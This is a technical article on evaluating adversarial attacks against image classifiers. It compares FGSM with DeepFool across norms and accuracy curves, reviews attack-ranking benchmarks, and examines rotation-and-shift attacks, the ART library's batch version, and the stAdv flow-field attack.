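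Using one ε for all images inflates FGSM's average. Suppose ten images need an ε of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. The smallest ε that fools nine of them is 0.09, so every image is counted as needing 0.09, although their average is only 0.055. DeepFool computes a separate distance for each image.

Other features of the method favour FGSM. FGSM only had to fool 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool's average includes the hardest tenth. CaffeNet also misclassified 42.6% of the clean images. If these count towards the 90%, FGSM only had to cause errors on another 47.4% of the images.

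The size of FGSM's changes also mattered when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks on the attacked images. After five more passes through the data, the Network in Network model's test error was 11.2% with DeepFool examples and 21.2% with FGSM examples, compared with 11.5% for clean images. Training on DeepFool examples made this network about 40% more robust, as measured by DeepFool, while FGSM examples made some networks less robust. To test whether size was the cause, the researchers doubled and tripled DeepFool's changes. Training with these larger changes produced a less robust network than training with the original ones, which supports their view that FGSM's changes were too large for good training data.

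### Each attack makes the smaller change in its own norm

FGSM's step is the best linear step for ℓ∞, so an ℓ2 comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose a linear classifier for two-pixel images has weights (1, 7), gives an image a score of 1, and changes the label when the score falls below 0. DeepFool's ℓ2 step is −(1/50) × (1, 7), which has an ℓ2 length of about 0.14. FGSM lowers both pixels by ε, which lowers the score by 8ε, so it needs an ε of 1/8 and its step has an ℓ2 length of about 0.18. Both steps end on the boundary, and a slightly longer step in the same direction would cross it.

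| Attack | Change to the two pixels | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, ℓ2 version | −0.02, −0.14 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| FGSM, smallest successful ε | −0.125, −0.125 | 0.177 | 0.125 |

DeepFool's change is smaller in ℓ2 and FGSM's is smaller in ℓ∞. Only FGSM reaches the boundary within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.13, and only DeepFool reaches it within an ℓ2 limit of 0.15. Each attack has found the smallest possible change in its own norm, so the difference is not due to a poor search.

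For a linear classifier with two classes and n pixel values, FGSM's smallest successful change is longer than DeepFool's in ℓ2 by a factor of

√n · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The factor is 1 if all weights have the same magnitude and √n if a single pixel has all the weight. It is 1.25 in the example above, and also about 1.25 for a large number of normally distributed weights. The choice of norm could therefore explain the gap of 25 on GoogLeNet only if a small share of the pixels dominated the gradient. The single ε and the inaccuracy of a single step probably contributed too.

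Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks, using the version of DeepFool that minimises this norm. They divided the largest pixel change by the largest pixel value in the image.

| Network and images | Relative ℓ∞ size, DeepFool | Relative ℓ∞ size, FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
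| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

DeepFool still made smaller changes, but FGSM's were now only 1.9 to 3 times as large. Part of the remaining gap comes from using one ε for all images. If the classifier were linear with two classes, both attacks would need the same ε on each of the ten images described earlier, but the 90% rule would still give 0.09 for FGSM and 0.055 for DeepFool, a ratio of 1.6. The ℓ∞ results are decent evidence that DeepFool found smaller changes on these networks, but they overstate the difference.

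### From distances to accuracy curves

Comparing the two accuracy curves is fairer. Dong and colleagues draw the DeepFool curve by treating an image as unaltered if its DeepFool change is larger than ε. For the FGSM curve, they search for the smallest ε that causes an error on each image.

Suppose that the two attacks need the following ℓ∞ sizes on ten correctly classified images, in units of 1/255.

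| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Smallest successful FGSM ε | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Three images have a DeepFool distance above 4/255 and six need an FGSM step above 4/255, so accuracy at that size is 30% under DeepFool and 60% under FGSM. At 8/255, accuracy is 30% under DeepFool and 20% under FGSM. Neither attack is stronger overall, because the accuracy curves cross, with DeepFool stronger at the smaller size and FGSM at the larger one. DeepFool also has the smaller median (3 against 5.5) and mean (5.2 against 5.6), but these don't show that it is weaker on the last three images.

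The accuracy curve for FGSM depends on whether each point tests one step size or every step size up to the limit. A longer FGSM step can fail on an image where a shorter one succeeded, so testing only ε = 8/255 may give a higher accuracy than counting an image as fooled if any ε up to 8/255 works. Counting any successful ε is the fairer comparison with DeepFool, because a limit of 8/255 also allows all smaller changes.

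An attack may also use less than its limit. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, address this problem in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, by comparing attacks with and without an additional cap on the change to each value. They measured the actual ℓ1 size of every successful capped change, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its limit. The capped changes were still more widely spread at matched sizes, so two changes of equal size in one norm can differ considerably. An experimenter could match FGSM to DeepFool in the same way, by running DeepFool on an image and then using the ℓ∞ size of its change as the limit for FGSM.

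Dong and colleagues tested both attacks in ℓ∞ on eight CIFAR-10 models. Their results give two points on each curve: the median distance, at which half the attacks have succeeded, and the accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Model | Median distance, FGSM | Median distance, DeepFool | Accuracy at 8/255, FGSM | Accuracy at 8/255, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 21.6% | 0.0% |
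| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 0.039 | 0.040 | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| DeepDefense (trained with a penalty) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 60.9% | 60.6% |
| Convex (certified training) | 0.017 | 0.015 | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 0.012 | 0.007 | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| RSE (random noise, averaged) | 0.020 | 0.021 | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| ADP (ensemble of networks) | 0.037 | 0.016 | 56.0% | 28.7% |

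DeepFool lowers accuracy more than FGSM on six of the eight models, often by a wide margin. On the two adversarially trained models, accuracies under the two attacks differ by at most half a percentage point. This may be because adversarial training makes a network closer to linear around each image, so both attacks change the image in almost the same way. Neither attack is close to the worst case on PGD-AT, where an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps reduced accuracy to 48.3%.

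FGSM clearly beats DeepFool only on RSE, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. As with FAB, a little noise may be enough to undo DeepFool's changes.

### Reversals under defence and transfer

The order can reverse when an experimenter makes the adversarial images on one model and tests them on another. In *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques*, a project report from Telecom Paris, Zheng (2020) used 100 CIFAR-10 images that an undefended ResNet-29 had classified correctly. Zheng made all the adversarial examples on this network and tested them with two defences. Wavelet approximation (WA) replaces the image with a lower-resolution version. Pixel deflection (PD) replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise.

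| Attack | Mean ℓ2 size | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, WA | Accuracy, PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 1.65 | 18% | 65% | 27% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.28 | 39% | 84% | 84% |
| DeepFool | 0.12 | 0% | 87% | 95% |

On the undefended network, DeepFool is stronger than FGSM with ε = 0.03, reducing accuracy to 0% compared with 18% for FGSM. With WA, accuracy is 87% on DeepFool images and 65% on FGSM images, and with PD the difference grows to 68 percentage points. WA alone causes 11% of clean images to be misclassified, so DeepFool lowers accuracy by only two more percentage points.

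Much of this reversal comes from the size of the changes. FGSM's changes with ε = 0.03 are about 14 times as long as DeepFool's. With ε = 0.005, they are only about twice as long, and the gap shrinks to three percentage points with WA and 11 with PD. Each percentage point represents one image, so a three-point gap is too small to support a ranking.

DeepFool's images are easy to repair because they sit just past the decision boundary. In the example with weights (1, 7), DeepFool's usual 2% overshoot takes the score from 1 to −0.02, while FGSM with ε = 0.3 takes it to −1.4. A filter that removed 2% of DeepFool's change would restore the original label, whereas FGSM's change would still succeed at half its size. This difference comes from how far each attack moves the image, not the direction. FGSM with the smallest successful ε would be just as easy to undo, and scaling up DeepFool's change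 would make it harder to undo.

Zheng found the same fragility with a classifier that receives both the image and a smoothed copy, six channels in all. The attacks altered all six, but the system kept only the three image channels and recomputed the copy from them. Accuracy was 85% under DeepFool, 48% under FGSM with ε = 0.005 and 18% with ε = 0.03. None of these attacks accounted for the recomputation, so the 85% doesn't show that the classifier resists small changes. Zheng also tried an attack designed to get around such processing steps, which sharply reduced the accuracy of the full defence when given enough iterations and a larger limit.

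Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, measured transfer between MNIST networks with the same architecture. They trained one on ordinary digits and 14 others on digits they had shifted, flipped or rotated. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled the ordinary network on 3,538 images, and on average 49.53% of these also fooled each of the other networks. DeepFool fooled the ordinary network on 4,844 images, but only 2.31% transferred. That is about 1,750 images per network for FGSM and 110 for DeepFool. FGSM also transferred better whichever of the 15 networks they attacked, with average rates of 34.55% to 60.41%, compared with 1.35% to 4.35% for DeepFool.

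Liao and colleagues explain that DeepFool's changes are subtler and more specific to the attacked network. Their settings widened the contrast. They gave FGSM a generous ε and set DeepFool's overshoot to one millionth instead of the original 0.02, so DeepFool's images barely crossed the decision boundary. They also combined the changes DeepFool computed for several networks in an ensemble, and kept adding to them until the networks failed or the total reached a size limit. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy to around 20%. DeepFool's directions can therefore harm several networks at once if the attack continues past the first boundary.

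These results also limit when DeepFool's distances can be converted into accuracy curves. A DeepFool image with an ℓ2 distance of 0.12 counts as a success at every larger limit on the network it was designed to fool. Fooling a second network may take a larger change, and DeepFool would not have used the rest of the limit to search for one. A transfer test should therefore let both attacks use the full limit.

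### Ranking many attacks within one norm

Ranking two attacks doesn't show how far either is from the best available. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss, the norm and the rule for taking steps, and combines them in every possible way. This gives 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. The eight known attacks include DeepFool and the multi-step version of FGSM, but not FGSM itself.

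Each attack has a curve of classifier accuracy against perturbation size. The lower envelope of these curves is the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size. The attacks were ranked by the area between their curves and the envelope, so an attack does well only if it stays close to the lowest accuracy across the whole range. No single attack reached the lowest accuracy at every size.

The older way of ranking attacks, by the perturbation size they need to reach a fixed accuracy or error rate, lets a few difficult images decide the ranking. Sheatsley and colleagues first compared attacks this way, using the size needed to reduce accuracy below 1% on MNIST. This would have misjudged DeepFool, whose ℓ2 curve dropped almost vertically at close to zero perturbation but levelled off before reaching 1%. Its required size was therefore recorded as infinite, and it ranked 136th of 192 ℓ2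 attacks. The original DeepFool paper used a threshold of 90% errors, which put FGSM at a disadvantage.

Sheatsley and colleagues also checked whether their rankings held across seven datasets, three of them with images, and between ordinary and adversarially trained models. Rankings were fairly stable within a norm, even when they took computing time into account, but did not carry over from one norm to another. CIFAR-10 rankings had little in common with those on the other datasets. In ℓ2 on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

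They found that steps based on the signs of the gradient, as in FGSM, beat ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 statistically significant comparisons where perturbation size was measured in ℓ2. So the rule that each kind of step is best in its own norm, which is exact for linear classifiers, is unreliable for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, following the gradient beat DeepFool's way of choosing a direction in about 30% of comparisons on ordinary models and 74% on adversarially trained ones. This fits the results of Dong and colleagues, where DeepFool's large lead on the ordinary network disappeared after adversarial training.

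*AttackBench*, by Cinà and colleagues, applies a similar idea to existing software, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Its software counts every query to the model, stops an attack that exceeds its query limit, and records the smallest successful change, even if the attack would have returned a larger one found later. Its reference curve uses the best result from any attack for each image, so it can lie below the envelope of Sheatsley and colleagues, which uses the best single attack at each size of change.

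The optimality score compares the areas under the curves:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the reference)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest size at which the reference curve reaches zero. For the ten images in the earlier example, ρ = 1 and, in units of 1/255, ε₀ = 10. If FGSM and DeepFool are the only attacks, the areas under the curves up to ε₀ are 5.6 for FGSM, 4.5 for DeepFool and 4.3 for the reference. DeepFool then scores 5.5 / 5.7, or 96%, and FGSM scores 4.4 / 5.7, or 77%. DeepFool scores higher even though FGSM leaves lower accuracy at 8/255, because the score also covers smaller sizes, where DeepFool is ahead.

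Cinà and colleagues average each attack's scores over several models so that an attack can't rank highly by doing well on just one. But the average can hide changes in ranking from one model to another. An attack that scores 90% on an ordinary model and 30% on a defended one has the same average as an attack that scores 60% on both.

An attack's score also depends on the software that runs it. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors in the code they tested.

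## Spatial transformation attacks: three procedures under one name

At least three procedures are called spatial transformation attacks. Engstrom and colleagues rotate and shift each image as a whole. The version in ART, as its developers described it in 2018, applies one rotation and one shift to an entire batch of images. The stAdv attack displaces each pixel separately. The three differ in the transformations they allow, how they search for them, or both, so a result for one is little evidence of how strong the others are.

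### Rotating and shifting the whole image

The attack of Engstrom and colleagues has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

For example, a rotation by 30° takes the pixel at (10, 0) to (8.66, 5.00), and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels then takes it to (11.66, 5.00).

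Positions like this one fall between the pixels of the new image, so the software has to compute values for the pixels themselves. It works out where in the original each new pixel comes from and averages the four original pixels around that point, giving more weight to the closer ones. This is called bilinear interpolation. Suppose a new pixel comes from the point (10.25, 6.5), and the four surrounding pixels have these values:

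| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | 0.80 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.300 |
| (11, 6) | 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.050 |
| (10, 7) | 0.60 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.225 |
| (11, 7) | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.025 |

The new value is the sum of the last column, 0.60. This averaging also blurs the image slightly. For instance, a horizontal shift of half a pixel replaces every value with the mean of two neighbours.

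Interpolation also makes the new image a smooth function of the angle and the two shifts almost everywhere. An attacker with white-box access can therefore follow the gradient of the loss with respect to these three parameters instead of the pixel values.

Engstrom and colleagues limit rotations to 30° in either direction and shifts to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on 299-pixel-wide ImageNet images. They fill the uncovered parts of the frame with black. A person would notice a 30° rotation at once, unlike an FGSM change of 8/255, but would normally still give the image its original label.

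### Five results from one allowed set

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks with ordinary training on three datasets.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

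On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random draw did, and left it about 60 percentage points higher than the grid search did. On ImageNet, the gradient search and the single draw were nearly equal in effect. Ten random draws lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did on all three datasets, with a twentieth as many steps.

The gap between ten draws and the grid comes from images that are misclassified under only a few transformations. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified under a random transformation, ten draws would leave only about 0.7% of the images correctly classified (0.6093^10 ≈ 0.007). The measured figure was 20.13%, so the images must differ greatly in how many transformations cause an error. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by counting those transformations for each image. Most images had only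 a few, while a significant fraction were misclassified on 20% or more of the grid. If 15 of the grid's 775 transformations cause an error on an image, ten random draws will miss all of them about 82% of the time.

The grid result is also an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because harmful transformations may lie between the grid points. On CIFAR-10, the angles are 2° apart and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart. The shifts are 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, so the grid may miss more harmful transformations there, and the worst-case accuracy could be well below 31.42%.

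The searches keep the same order of strength on networks trained on rotated and shifted images, but the gaps between them change. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with one random transformation per image from the same allowed set. Its accuracy was 90.02% on clean images, 85.92% under the gradient search, 79.92% under ten draws and 58.92% under the grid. Ten draws came within 18 percentage points of the grid on the ordinary network and within 21 points on this one, but the accuracy loss they caused was most of the grid's on the ordinary network and only about a third of it on this one. On the ImageNet network trained the same way, accuracy was 65.96% on clean images, 66.05% under the gradient search and 32.90% under the grid.

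### Rotations, shifts and their combination

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid search with rotations alone and with shifts alone.

| Grid search, ordinary training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| Both | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Rotations did more damage than shifts on every dataset, but this only compares rotations of 30° with shifts of 3 or 24 pixels. It doesn't show that rotation is more harmful in general.

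On MNIST, combining shifts and rotations causes many more errors than using either alone. Shifts alone cause errors on 10.20% of the images and rotations alone on 29.02%, including images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Together they can account for at most 39.22% of the images, but the full grid of combinations causes errors on 73.98%. At least 34.76% of the images are therefore classified correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone in the grid, but misclassified under some combination of the two. An attack that searched first for the worst angle and then for the worst shift might miss many of these.

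The effect of shifts also depends on whether the network was trained with random cropping. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet crops each image at a random position, which amounts to shifting it. When Engstrom and colleagues left this step out, accuracy under shifts alone fell from 66.17% to 46.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.42% to 45.17% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The same spatial attack can thus give quite different results on two networks that both count as ordinary.

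### Why the gradient search fails

The gradient search has enough steps, since each one covers 1% of a parameter's range and 200 steps can cross the whole range twice. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. A search that climbs from a random starting point stops at the nearest one.

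Suppose a network misclassifies an image only when the rotation is between −24° and −20°, and the loss has another, lower peak at 8°. A gradient search that starts at 3° climbs to 8° and stays there, because moving towards −22° would first lower the loss. The MNIST loss surfaces had fewer low peaks, but they had large flat areas where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

For 50 random images from each dataset, Engstrom and colleagues marked every rotation angle at which the network failed. These angles often formed several separate ranges, so a network that classifies an image correctly at 10° and 20° may still get it wrong at 15°.

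PGD also climbs the loss step by step, and it works well against ordinary networks. Earlier experiments with pixel changes found that it reaches peaks of similar height from different starting points, so it matters little which peak it finds. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this kind of search works less well for spatial attacks because they have so few parameters. With only three parameters, a rotation attack has far fewer ways around a dip in the loss than a pixel attack, which can change 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

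The small number of parameters also makes the problem solvable, because a computer can try every combination of values on a grid. This exhaustive search is practical for rotations and shifts but not for FGSM's allowed set, where trying just five values for each of the 3,072 pixel values would require a number of images more than 2,100 digits long. The best search for one kind of attack may be nearly useless for another, so a comparison that used gradient steps throughout to treat all attacks equally would favour the pixel attacks.

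### Whether cropping explains the errors

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image 3 pixels sideways and 3 pixels up removes about 18% of its pixels. The network might therefore fail because part of the object is missing, rather than because the object has moved.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could push any of it out of view. They trained new networks on the padded images and repeated the attacks.

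| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, normal frame | CIFAR-10, black canvas | ImageNet, normal frame | ImageNet, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62% | 91.81% | 75.96% | 73.60% |
| One random transformation | 60.93% | 70.23% | 63.39% | 46.59% |
| Worst of 10 | 20.13% | 25.51% | 47.83% | 29.51% |
| Grid, shifts only | 66.17% | 83.38% | 60.42% | 28.03% |
| Grid, rotations only | 24.71% | 12.44% | 44.98% | 23.81% |
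| Full grid | 2.80% | 6.55% | 31.42% | 15.38% |

The full grid still greatly reduced accuracy when padding kept the whole image in view, and on ImageNet it did more damage than without padding, so loss of content cannot be the main cause. It may still contribute to the harm from shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under shifts alone was 17 percentage points higher when the images were padded with black. The comparison is imperfect because the padded images required newly trained networks, which may differ in other ways.

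Filling the empty corners with something other than black also affects the results. Engstrom and colleagues tried filling them with a mirror reflection of the image at its border. Networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. The filling is therefore part of the allowed set, and the attacks in two studies that both permit 30° and 3 pixels differ if one fills with black and the other with reflections.

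### The toolbox version

Many experimenters take the attack from a software library. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the technical report on the ART library, credits ART's spatial transformation attack to Engstrom and colleagues but describes a different procedure. The software uses a grid search to find the one combination of rotation and shift that works best for the batch as a whole, and applies it to every image. Nicolae and colleagues point out that the resulting change is in some sense "universal".

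Choosing one transformation for a whole batch is a weaker attack than choosing one for each image, even when the allowed set is the same. Suppose a batch has four images. A rotation of −20° makes the classifier mislabel only the first and fourth, 20° only the second, and 10° only the third. A search for each image finds an error every time, so accuracy is 0%. A search for the whole batch selects −20°, which leaves accuracy at 50%.

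The result also depends on how the experimenter divides the images into batches. If the first and fourth images form one batch and the second and third form another, the procedure makes the classifier get three of the four images wrong, so accuracy is 25%. With one image per batch, accuracy is 0%. Batching normally affects only speed and memory, but here it also changes how strong the attack appears.

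Engstrom and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much weaker a whole-batch search could be on real images. The worst single transformation for a whole test set does at least as much damage as the average one, and no more than the worst transformation chosen separately for each image. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a whole-batch search would therefore lie between 2.80% and about 61%. The upper figure is approximate because it comes from random draws, and a coarse grid may have a slightly different average. This range is too wide for a whole-batch result to replace a result from the original attack.

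It's unclear whether the current software still works as described in 2018. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in a copy from June 2026, describes a grid search over rotations and shifts that uses only black-box queries "to find optimal attack parameters". It doesn't specify whether the software finds them for each image or for the batch. An experimenter can avoid the problem by running the attack on one image at a time, with a new attack object for each.

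Libraries also use similar names for different attacks. ART's SpatialTransformation class rotates and shifts the image, while the SpatialTransformAttack class in advertorch, a PyTorch library, implements stAdv. If a paper mentions only "the spatial transformation attack", readers would need to know which library the experiments used to tell which attack it is.

Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* include a rotation and shift attack that can search a regular grid or draw transformations at random. It can also stop at the first error it finds. This saves queries and doesn't change whether the attack succeeds, but the image it returns may not be the one with the highest loss. Foolbox measures shifts in pixels and ART measures them in percent of the image size, so on a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 3 means 3 pixels in Foolbox and slightly less than one pixel in ART.

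### stAdv: a displacement for every pixel

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced stAdv, which replaces the three parameters with a flow field. The field has one flow vector (Δu, Δv) for each pixel of the new image. For example, a pixel at (10, 7) with the flow vector (0.25, −0.5) takes its value from the point (10.25, 6.5). With the pixel values in the interpolation example above, that value would be 0.60.

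A flow field for a CIFAR-10 image contains 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 numbers, too many for a grid search, so stAdv follows gradients instead. Judging by the success rates below, gradient search seems to work much better for flow fields than for rotations. One plausible reason is that 2,048 adjustable numbers offer far more ways around a dip in the loss than the three used in the rotation attack.

The search minimises a sum of two parts:

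L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first part, L_adv, measures how far the network is from predicting the wrong label the attacker wants. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, or zero once the target class has the highest score. If the correct class has a score of 7 and the target class a score of 4, L_adv is 3. If a distortion changes these scores to 5.0 and 5.2, L_adv is 0, and changing the scores further cannot reduce it.

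The second part is the smoothness penalty, which keeps the distortion from tearing the image apart. For every pixel p and each of its neighbours q, it adds the length of the difference between their flow vectors:

L_flow = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

The penalty is zero for neighbouring pixels that move together and otherwise equals the size of the difference between their displacements. The weight τ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the gap in scores. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their main experiments, so narrowing the gap by one point offsets 20 units of penalty. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients.

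The flow fields they found tend to be strongest along the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike whichever wrong label the attack targeted, but the direction of the displacement changed with the label.

stAdv's result depends on the scale of the network's scores when τ, the weight on the smoothness penalty, is fixed. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks L_adv to a tenth, while the smoothness penalty stays the same. The penalty then has more influence on the search, which may distort the image less and stop before the label changes. DeepFool's steps don't depend on the scale of the scores.

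### Success rates without a size limit

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on undefended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy | stAdv success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 98.58% | 99.95% |
| MNIST, model B | 98.94% | 99.98% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.11% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 93.16% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 95.82% | 98.84% |

These rates are impressive for a targeted attack, but stAdv penalizes distortion without setting a fixed limit on it. As with DeepFool, a success rate near 100% shows that the search rarely gets stuck, but doesn't show how much it had to distort the images. Comparing the 98.84% with the 2.80% accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues report for their grid search would be misleading, because their attack was limited to rotations of 30° and translations of 3 pixels, succeeded with any wrong label, and ran against a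 different network.

In further experiments, Xiao and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.05 for each image, looking for the least distortion that still produced the target label. Used this way, stAdv is close to a smallest-change attack. They summarised the flow fields with two averages, one based on the displacements and one based on the differences between neighbouring displacements.

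| Images | Average difference between neighbours | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00826 | 0.0518 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00221 | 0.00276 |
| ImageNet-type | 0.000285 | 0.000211 |

Both are root mean squares, so large displacements count for more than in an ordinary average. Their unit is unclear. If it were pixels, the typical displacement on MNIST would be a twentieth of a pixel, which seems too little to make a network mistake a 0 for a 2. The numbers may instead be in coordinates scaled to the image size. Nobody can convert them into pixel shifts like those of Engstrom and colleagues without knowing the scale.

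### What people saw

Xiao and colleagues wanted stAdv images to look natural, so they tested them on people. They made 600 altered images to attack Inception-v3, using the ImageNet-like development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an altered image and its original side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the one that looked more realistic. Each participant could judge at most 50 pairs, and each pair received about five judgements.

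The 93 participants made 2,740 choices and picked the altered image in 47.01% of them, with a stated uncertainty of 1.96 percentage points. If they couldn't tell the images apart, the expected figure would be 50%. Xiao and colleagues fairly conclude that their images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones, but the participants were probably not just guessing. The result of 2,740 independent guesses would typically differ from 50% by about one percentage point, and this one differed by three. However, each person made many choices, so the choices were not fully independent, and the evidence for a small visible difference is suggestive at best.

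The study compared each stAdv image only with its own original and included no FGSM images, so it can't show that people find stAdv more realistic than FGSM. Xiao and colleagues make that claim elsewhere in the paper, but they base it on example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FGSM had a limit of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively, and they did not measure the difference.

The result may not carry over to smaller images either. By Xiao and colleagues' averages, the displacement in the ImageNet-type images was about 13 times smaller than on CIFAR-10 and 245 times smaller than on MNIST, so the participants saw the mildest distortions in the paper. They also judged realism, which is a stricter condition than the usual one for an adversarial example. A photograph rotated by 30° would probably do badly in such a test, although people would easily recognise what it shows.

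### No common unit among the geometric attacks

These attacks all move pixels, but they can't be compared directly with each other, let alone with FGSM, because an angle, a shift and a smoothness penalty measure different things. The table gives all three measures for some simple changes to a 32 by 32 image, with the penalty calculated over each pixel's four nearest neighbours.

| Change | Angle | Largest displacement | Smoothness penalty |
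|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 pixels | 0° | 3 pixels | 0 |
| Shift by 10 pixels | 0° | 10 pixels | 0 |
| One inner pixel displaced by 1 pixel | – | 1 pixel | 8 |
| Rotation by 1° | 1° | 0.4 pixels | 69 |
| Rotation by 30° | 30° | 11.3 pixels | 2,054 |

Shifting the whole image gives every pixel the same flow vector. The differences between neighbouring vectors are then zero, so stAdv's penalty is also zero, however far the image moves. A shift of 10 pixels, for example, far exceeds the limit set by Engstrom and colleagues but incurs no penalty under stAdv.

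A rotation by an angle θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r · sin(θ/2), and the flow vectors of any two neighbouring pixels differ by 2 · sin(θ/2). A 1° rotation moves even the corners of the image by less than half a pixel, but the small differences add up over almost 4,000 pairs of neighbours. The 10-pixel shift is therefore about 26 times the size of the 1° rotation when measured by largest displacement, but the rotation is the larger change when measured by smoothness penalty.

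A flow field can represent any rotation or shift, but stAdv's penalty rules out many of the transformations that the grid search finds. At τ = 0.05, a 30° rotation adds a penalty equal to about 103 points of score difference, far more than the attack could usually gain. Shifts add no penalty, and the MNIST results hint that stAdv uses them. There, the average displacement is about six times the average difference in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so the pixels moved largely together. A broad, gentle distortion could also produce this ratio. On CIFAR-10 the two averages are nearly equal, and on the ImageNet-type images the average displacement is the smaller of the two.

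Because the penalty is a sum over all pixels, it also grows with the size of the image. The penalty for a 1° rotation rises from 69 on a CIFAR-10 image to about 6,200 on an image of 299 by 299 pixels. The same value of τ therefore allows very different amounts of distortion on different datasets.

### Looking for the smallest transformation

Some methods search for the smallest transformation that causes an error, much as DeepFool searches for the smallest pixel change. The first was Manitest, which Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015. Engstrom and colleagues credit that paper with the first observation that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard used the size of the smallest harmful transformation to compare network architectures and training methods.

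ManiFool, by Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, uses gradients for the same aim. It measures the size of a transformation by geodesic distance. An image traces a curved path through the space of all images as it gradually rotates or shifts, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path from the original to the transformed image. This puts rotations and shifts on a single scale, unlike the separate limits of 30° and 3 pixels.

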